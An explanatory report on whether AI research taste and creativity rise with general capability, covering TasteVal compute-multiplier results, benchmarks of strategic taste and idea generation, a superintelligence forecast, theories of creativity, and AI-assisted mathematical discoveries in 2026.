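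Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another task that they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion. The pool is unfiltered web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese down to 12 million of Zulu. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts text in the nine languages, each weighted equally.

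A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later ideas. The Researcher must then decide whether to remove spam, how often to repeat the small amount of Zulu, and which of these questions to test first. It sees its score on one set of texts, but its final result comes from a second, hidden set.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

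### The compute multiplier

A researcher's compute multiplier is the amount of experimental computation a human expert needs to reach a result, divided by the amount the researcher needs to reach the same result. If the best human attempt ends at a certain score after 40 GPU-hours, and a model first reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model finishes its 40 hours with a score the expert reached in 4 hours, its multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

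This method works poorly when the two are very far apart, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale. They take the geometric mean of the multipliers over six runs per task, and then over the tasks.

The experiments run one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that half as many chips would produce the same result in the same time. A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't use the results of one experiment to design another that is already running.

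### What TasteVal found

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives the compute multipliers and final scores of ten of them. Final scores are scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
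| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard setup whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. It also cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

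The baseline takes the best of several human attempts, while each model's figure is an average over its runs, which makes the comparison harder for the models. But the experts may have found the setup awkward. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposed experiments per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and most of the rejected human proposals were too vague. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, so the rejections probably had only a limited effect on the multipliers.

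The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Growth per year rose from 1.8-fold to 16-fold. The best-fitting date for the change is 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's multiplier, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models similarly.

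Final scores rose less dramatically, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no significant change in December 2025. The two trends are compatible because the last improvements to a solution take far more computation than the first. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, each doubling of the multiplier went with a final score about 50% higher. The increase was about 25% between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, and only 9% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5.

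The multiplier may therefore be accelerating partly because small leads in quality correspond to many hours of computation. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 does not produce solutions 2.3 times as good, but the multiplier is still informative for an AI company, because its researchers also work on already well-tuned systems, where each further gain takes a lot of compute.

### More thinking and fewer experiments

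A researcher can sometimes avoid an experiment by thinking harder about what it would show. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by varying how much Opus 5.0 reasoned. Its multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum.

They also built a version that had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This version read more widely, wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, and stated in advance what would make it stop an experiment early. It cost 53% more, and on six of the tasks it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, though the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) means there may have been no improvement.

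Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree about whether faster thinking would speed up AI research if experiments stayed slow. In these results, extra thinking seems to replace some experiments, but far from all of them.

Predicting results remains difficult for models. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment and the earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict the experiment's score. They measured errors relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61, while random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

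### Judging whether an improvement is real

Training the same network twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores, so a change can appear to help by luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different starting values.

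Suppose that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a researcher compares one run of the old version with one run of a new version that is no better. The difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so the new version will look at least 1 point better 24% of the time. At that rate, about five out of 20 useless changes will look like improvements of at least 1 point. Averaging four runs of each version reduces the number to between one and two, but uses four times as much compute.

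Research taste includes knowing when a result is worth repeating. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, and it rarely gave up on an idea partway through. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement.

Even so, Fable 5.1 had a higher multiplier than the experts. Its other strengths may have made up for this weakness. Or the weakness may matter little on these tasks, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose them for their fast and precise scoring. It would matter more at an AI company that adopted many small changes on weak evidence and then trained a very large model with all of them.

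### Hiding the scoring rule

AI companies rarely have a perfect measure of progress. For instance, they want a model that is useful to customers, so they must design tests that they hope track usefulness. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked.

Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the scoring rule while they worked, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who could not see it.

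Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 was therefore also better at deciding what to measure, although the two models lost similar proportions of their multipliers.

TasteVal might also understate a model's ability because it divides the work between a Researcher and a Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved when it was only the Researcher.

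### Does taste rise in proportion to general ability?

Jaffe and Sherburn come closest to measuring Chalmers's proportionality thesis. They plot the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's general capability.

The slope changes at GPT-5.2, which has an ECI of 153.5. Below that level, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points. Above it, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8. If it doubles every d points, a gain of 10 points multiplies it by 2^(10/d):

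| Models | Points per doubling | Effect of a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to GPT-5.2 | 15.7 | 1.6 times |
| From GPT-5.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 times |
| From GPT-5.2, slow end of the interval | 8.8 | 2.2 times |
| From GPT-5.2, fast end of the interval | 3.1 | 9.4 times |

Taken at face value, this means that each gain in general ability now brings a larger gain in taste than before, the opposite of diminishing returns. But the ECI has no natural unit, and the change in slope would disappear if each point above 153.5 were counted as 3.4 points.

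The time horizon is a more concrete unit than ECI points. If five ECI points still correspond to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the multiplier rose 1.25-fold with each doubling before GPT-5.2 and has risen 2.1-fold with each doubling since. The multiplier has therefore grown nearly in proportion to the time horizon in the recent period. The relationship would be much weaker for final scores, because they have grown much more slowly than the multiplier.

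Even an exactly proportional result on TasteVal would address only part of Chalmers's thesis. He asks how intelligent a system each designer could create, whereas TasteVal measures how efficiently a model improves small projects on one chip. Nobody has measured how much more intelligent the next Claude model would be if Opus 5.5 directed its development instead of Opus 4.8.

### Other explanations for the link

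General capability and taste both rise with release date, so they would appear related even if neither affected the other. Newer models were also trained on more recent machine-learning papers, which could improve their choice of experiments without any gain in general ability. Most of the models could search the web during the test, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

The reasoning-effort experiment avoids the problem of dates because it compares Opus 5.0 at low and maximum effort, with the same model and training in both cases. Opus 5.0 chose experiments better when it reasoned more. More reasoning also improves performance in many other fields, so the result supports a real link between general ability and taste, but it can't show whether the two increase in proportion.

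Comparing models of similar ability is a harder test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their compute multipliers are 1.60, 1.72 and 0.59. Astra has the highest ECI score and Fable has the highest multiplier, though the two models are too close for the difference to mean much.

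The gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more surprising. On the recent trend, two more ECI points should raise the multiplier by a factor of 1.35, but Fable's is 2.9 times as high as Sol's. Lee also reports separate scores for software engineering, where Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164. Skill at software work may therefore predict taste better than the overall score does, but three models are too few to tell. The ECI seems to predict taste reliably across large gaps in ability but not small ones.

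If companies train their best general models on research tasks, that could also explain part of the relationship. But Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, in which case the gains so far would be a by-product of general progress.

SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026) reports that a startup called Inherent trained a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) to choose experiments well. The company says the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating scientific papers. If so, a developer can improve an AI's ability to choose experiments without building a more generally intelligent system.

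### Choosing the problem

TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test strategic taste. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tests strategic taste in political science with SnyderBench, a benchmark named after James Snyder, an expert on American politics who was Hall's doctoral adviser.

They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics and showed them summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good work. Each model made 15 attempts. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Both groups judged which study would answer its question more convincingly and which would teach more about something important.

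Graders preferred GPT-4's proposed study designs only 9% of the time. Almost all leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Newer models look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is affected.

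Most models did much worse at choosing the question than at design. In the Chinese news report *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, 杨 (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 93% win rate on design but says that no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons on the question. Astra did worse on the question than some of OpenAI's cheaper models. Only Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder.

This suggests that strategic taste has improved more slowly than tactical taste, at least in political science. However, Hall and Myers found that the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Random grading pulls every win rate towards 50%, which makes it hard for any model to win clearly, but it can't explain why graders placed many models' questions well below Snyder's. The comparison on design has a different weakness, since many of Snyder's papers are decades old and methods have improved since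 then.

### Using human judgement as the standard

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, despite their high scores on general benchmarks.

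With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the test can't rank the models reliably. The human standard was also hard to establish. Researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time at first, and 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and the analysis kept only their most confident judgements. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in score then raised agreement to 77%. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models, unlike the researchers, had no chance to discuss and revise their answers.

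A benchmark can use what researchers do next instead of asking for opinions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another's ideas.

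The proposals matched human papers more often on the problem than on the approach. For example, one human paper is about adapting a trained model of an environment when the environment changes. Its method adjusts a small set of extra parameters while the model runs. An AI proposal addressed the same problem by leaving the network unchanged and looking up stored observations.

To test whether the AI proposals were worse than the human papers or just different, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers score 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. On a 0 to 100 scale of expected success, the AI proposals averaged 50 and the human papers averaged 71. AI proposals with no counterpart among the human papers averaged 47, which is evidence that the models had not found good directions that people had missed.

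These results seem to contradict SnyderBench, where models were better at designing studies than at choosing questions. But two papers can easily share a broad problem, while even human researchers rarely share a detailed plan. Matching human work is also a doubtful measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. The six models did not include the strongest ones from OpenAI or Anthropic.

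Open-ended work can also go wrong after someone has chosen a good problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original papers' authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. Models also did worse on METR's tasks that need judgement than on its automatically scored ones, so TasteVal's clear scores probably make models look more capable than they would be in less structured research.

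### The effect on a forecast of superintelligence

The AI Futures Model, a computer simulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes research taste as one cause of faster progress. In some runs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. Before TasteVal, it had to rely on expert judgement to set how fast taste improves.

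Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that rate with their own and ran the model 10,000 times. ASI in the table stands for artificial superintelligence.

| | Earlier rate | TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of ASI | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They describe the result as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research at AI companies as on TasteVal's small tasks, that the rate since December 2025 continues, and that unmeasured parts of taste improve at the same rate. The other settings are the ones Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, chose in August 2026. He and two of his colleagues on the model also supported the design of TasteVal.

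The evidence for the faster rate is still limited. It comes from models released within a single year, and the 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points includes the earlier figure of about 8. Progress could also slow if it starts to depend on new ideas, since none of the solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn checked contained a newly invented component.

The assumption about unmeasured parts of taste is the hardest to defend, because most models have improved little at choosing questions on SnyderBench. If overall taste is the geometric mean of skill at choosing problems and skill at designing experiments, and only the second improves, taste would double every 9.2 ECI points, slightly more slowly than in the original forecast.

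## Imagination and creativity

A common objection to Good's argument is that a system could reason better than any person and still lack the imagination to come up with new designs. It might solve every problem people gave it and debug every program, but still depend on people for the ideas that change a field. More intelligence would then stop improving AI design once people had too few new ideas.

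If creativity had little to do with intelligence, and AI design depended mostly on creativity, the more intelligent of two systems would often be the worse designer. Good's definition rules this out because inventing is an intellectual activity, but the objection still applies to real systems with uneven abilities.

Imagination is representing something that is not the case and working out what would follow. Before 2017, most neural networks for language read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, a method called recurrence. A designer could imagine a network without recurrence. It could process all the words at once, so training would make better use of parallel chips. But it would lose track of word order, so the designer would have to supply the order another way. Google researchers published such a network, the transformer, in 2017.

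Creativity is producing something new and valuable, and it does not always involve imagination. The random search that led to Primer, an improved version of the transformer, produced a useful design without representing anything. Imagination can also occur without creativity, as when an engineer correctly predicts that a higher learning rate will make a training run fail.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

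In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Only historically new ideas advance a field, but someone who independently rediscovers an old idea may show just as much creativity. It is hard to test whether a language model has rediscovered an idea independently, because the idea may have been in its training data.

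Boden also described three ways of arriving at a new idea. One of them, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In 2015, for example, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed the physics of diffusion, the process that spreads a drop of ink through water. They gradually added noise to images until nothing recognisable was left, then trained a network to reverse each step. Many image generators now work this way.

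Exploratory creativity means finding out what an existing set of rules allows. In 2020, for example, Noam Shazeer of Google tried several formulas for one small part of the transformer. One of them, SwiGLU, is now standard in many language models, though Shazeer did not explain why it worked.

Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The transformer is a plausible example, because it dropped recurrence, which most designers had treated as necessary. But researchers had been adding attention, the transformer's main mechanism, to recurrent networks since 2014. Someone who sees attention and recurrence as two optional parts could call the transformer exploratory, so which of Boden's categories it fits depends on what one thinks the rules were.

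### Can a machine originate anything?

Ada Lovelace raised the best-known doubt about machine creativity in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If this is true of all computers, a more intelligent machine will carry out orders better, but every new idea in AI will still come from a person.

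Alan Turing replied in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking how anyone could be certain that their own original work did not grow from what others had taught them. He also reported that machines often surprised him, because knowing a machine's rules does not mean knowing all their consequences. Surprise is weak evidence of creativity, since a random number generator is surprising too. But Turing also proposed machines that learn, and expected their teachers to be largely ignorant of what went on inside them. This describes neural networks well. Developers do not know how to order a network to do most of what it learns, which undermines Lovelace's premise. On Turing's view, nothing in principle prevents a more intelligent machine from being more original.

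The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought works somewhat like evolution. It needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting among the variants, and a way of keeping those selected. He called the variation blind, meaning that the thinker produces ideas without knowing which will succeed. On this account, even an unintelligent machine can be creative if it produces enough variants and tests them well. Greater intelligence helps mainly with selection, because it lets a system reject bad ideas before testing them.

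Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, agreed that discovery is a search but thought that rules of thumb guide it. His best-known evidence was BACON, a program he developed with Pat Langley and others. If two quantities rise together, BACON looks at their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it looks at their product. If a quantity stays constant, BACON reports a law. These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law of planetary motion from each planet's distance from the Sun (D, with Earth's as 1) and the length of its year (P, in Earth years):

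| | Earth | Mars | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | 1.52 | 5.20 |
| P | 1.00 | 1.88 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| D²/P | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.28 |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is constant.

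David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that people had given BACON exactly the quantities it needed, whereas Kepler first had to work out which ones mattered. Still, if Simon was otherwise right, a more intelligent machine has better rules of thumb and needs fewer trials to find something new, so creativity should rise with intelligence.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart from every existing program, and that nobody knows how to program it. He calls an explanation good if its details are hard to vary. A Greek myth attributed winter to a goddess's grief, but a different story about different gods would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but changing its details would ruin the explanation, which also implies that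 Australia has summer in December.

If Deutsch is right, higher scores on existing tests bring a machine no closer to this ability. But he also thinks any machine that had it could understand whatever people can, and would differ from them only in speed and memory. His view is hard to test on language models, because when one succeeds at something new, a defender of it can say the explanation was already somewhere in the model's training data.

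### Intelligence and creativity in people

Psychologists mostly measure creative potential with tests of divergent thinking, in which people give many different answers to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. The psychologists score the number of answers (fluency), their variety (flexibility) and how unusual they are (originality).

*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* reports that a 2005 meta-analysis by Kyung Hee Kim found an average correlation of only 0.17 between intelligence and creativity. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and obtained 0.25. They attribute the increase to correcting for measurement error, because such error makes correlations look smaller than they are. For example, if both tests had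 a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.175.

Even the higher figure is modest. It means that the more intelligent of two people picked at random has a 58% chance of being the better divergent thinker, compared with 55% using Kim's figure. These tests also differ greatly from designing a training algorithm, which requires knowledge that takes years to acquire as well as unusual ideas.

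An average correlation between intelligence and creativity can hide differences between IQ ranges. According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity up to an IQ of about 120 and makes no difference beyond that. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, tested 568 Chinese children aged 11 to 13 and found that the threshold varied with the measure of creativity, from an IQ of 109 for fluency and flexibility to 117 for originality.

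*A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* traces the threshold hypothesis to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who instead claimed that high intelligence was almost necessary for creativity but did not guarantee it. On a graph, people's scores would then fill a triangle, with less intelligent people all low in creativity and highly intelligent people anywhere from low to high. Average creativity would keep rising with intelligence across the whole range, so Guilford's claim gives no reason to expect that intelligence stops mattering.

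Real achievements also count against the idea that intelligence stops helping creativity above some threshold. *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* reports that creative achievement benefits from higher intelligence even at fairly high levels, although tests of creative potential do show a threshold. In the long-term studies of gifted children, higher scorers within the top 1% went on to earn more patents. One explanation is that an achievement requires thinking of an idea, developing it and making it work, and intelligence helps with all three. Designing AI is more like these achievements than like a test of creative potential, such as listing uses for a brick.

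### Research ideas from language models

In people, it is hard to separate coming up with unusual ideas from making them work. Two Stanford experiments did this for AI. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each for a better way to prompt language models. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics. It read related papers, generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

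A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing their source. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Feasibility and overall scores did not differ significantly.

The comparison favoured the AI in one respect. Most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent submitted its highest-ranked ideas from a pool of 4,000 per topic, though only about 200 of those were distinct. Reviewers agreed with each other about which ideas were good only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

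The second experiment tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or an AI idea. The participants spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The table gives the average scores of the same ideas before and after they were carried out.

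| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects this could be chance. Before the experiments, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. One AI idea, for instance, turned out to be little better than prompting the model to show empathy. Six AI ideas had also included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic tests, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

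The ideas seemed new but were less valuable than they looked. The result applies to a 2024 model, which was far less capable than the leading models of 2026. The task also covered only prompting methods, which are easy to test but make up a small part of AI design.

Newer models still produce a narrower range of ideas than people do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones.

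This apparent strong preference for combinational creativity may come partly from the prompt, which gave the models several papers and told them to look for gaps across them. The human authors had no such prompt, and their ideas had already passed peer review. The automatic grader rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones about the problem they addressed, so the individual ideas were not necessarily vague.

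Producing more combinations does not seem to solve the problem. In one test of the IdeaTaste benchmark, Zhong and colleagues had AI agents read one another's proposals about automated research. The proposals contained 3,441 different pairings of a task with a method, compared with 2,871 in the same number of human papers. Yet the AI pairings covered only about half of the human work, weighted by how often people used each pairing. In another test, the researchers made groups of proposals up to 17 times larger, but the match with human ideas levelled off well below the human level.

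Failing to match human papers could be a sign of originality. Jiang's *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 AI ideas with papers people later published, and found that ideas an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But nobody else is about to publish a truly original idea, so some negative correlation is to be expected. IdeaTaste's reviewers gave unmatched AI proposals low scores, which is better evidence that those proposals were weak.

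If Campbell is right, testing ideas and building on the successes should help more than producing more ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically carried out models' ideas for training language models. An evolutionary search, which used the results to guide new proposals, clearly beat the starting solutions. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to make successful outputs more likely, raised the average quality of the ideas but not the quality of the best ones, which can matter much more in research. The models had settled on simple ideas that reliably worked.

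### Two mathematical discoveries

In 2026, AI systems settled two famous mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. Mathematics is a useful test of creativity because a correct proof shows conclusively that an idea worked.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Paul Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal model at OpenAI disproved this in May 2026 by finding arrangements that exceed the limit for some fixed ε. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which works roughly as follows:

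1. Start with Erdős's square grid. A step of a units across and b units up has length √(a² + b²). Some lengths are possible in many directions, with 8 steps of length √5, 16 of length √65 and 32 of length √1,105. Shrink the grid so that such a length becomes 1, and most points have many neighbours at distance 1.
2. Treat each grid point as a number, a + bi, where i² = −1. Then replace these numbers with a richer number system, which forms a grid in more dimensions.
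3. Let the number of dimensions grow without limit, using number systems whose complexity per dimension stays bounded. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that such systems exist.
4. Project the points back onto the plane in a way that preserves the unit distances.

The ε in the simplified proof is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero refutes the conjecture.

Most of the ideas behind the construction were already in the literature. According to Alon and colleagues, a new element was letting the number of dimensions grow. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid. To find it, a person would have had to know the relevant theory, spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove what most experts believed, and persist with other number systems. Bloom attributes the model's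 success to superhuman patience and wide technical knowledge.

The discovery also fits the definition of imagination, because it involved working out what might follow if a widely held belief were false. The model's written reasoning includes the suggestion that very complicated number systems might be "a source of possible counterexamples".

Another of the nine, Timothy Gowers, proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could complete the proof in time t after receiving a hint of k bits. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^k hints, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. "Look for a counterexample" might be only one bit, although it would count as more bits for someone who firmly believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the whole hint for this proof is fairly short. He thinks a related 2010 result by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a much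 longer one, because it depended on several surprising ideas.

By this measure, creativity is a matter of degree. A system can find a proof that needs a longer hint by searching faster or by guessing better which hints to try first, much as Simon's account suggests. Gowers expected AI to get beyond proofs that need only short hints, and he bet that it would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

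The other discovery concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, as it is in the example, the map must have a polynomial inverse.

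On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens reports that he found it using Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao writes that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. This is evidence that something guided the search towards the right maps, rather than purely blind variation.

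Both results are hard to reconcile with Lovelace's claim, since nobody could have ordered a machine to carry out a disproof that nobody knew. They are less of a problem for Deutsch. Bloom says the unit distance result introduces no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. People also chose both problems. But many excellent mathematicians had worked on the unit distance problem without solving it, so a system can surpass people at discovery by exploring and combining existing ideas.

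### Invention in machine-learning experiments

TasteVal, the test of research taste, provides similar evidence from AI research itself. Jaffe and Sherburn classified solutions by how new they were:

- **Tuned:** follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings.
- **Composed:** combines published components in a way that nobody has published, using each essentially unchanged.
- **Modified:** changes the structure of at least one published component.
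- **Invented:** contains at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

They labelled 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and none was Invented. They also checked about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected ones, and again found no inventions. None of the human experts' submissions was Invented either; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified.

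These figures therefore do not show that people have a creative ability that models lack. The human percentages are consistent with a sample of 25 submissions, and a sample that size could contain no inventions even if the true rate were as high as 11%. The tasks also gave little reason to invent, because adapting known methods is usually safer than developing a new one when there are 40 hours on one chip and a score to maximise.

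Successful runs tended to use newer combinations. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, while most were Composed in runs above that level. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of any model's submissions was Modified. More capable models therefore seem to move beyond adjusting settings, although the labels can't show whether the greater novelty caused the better results.

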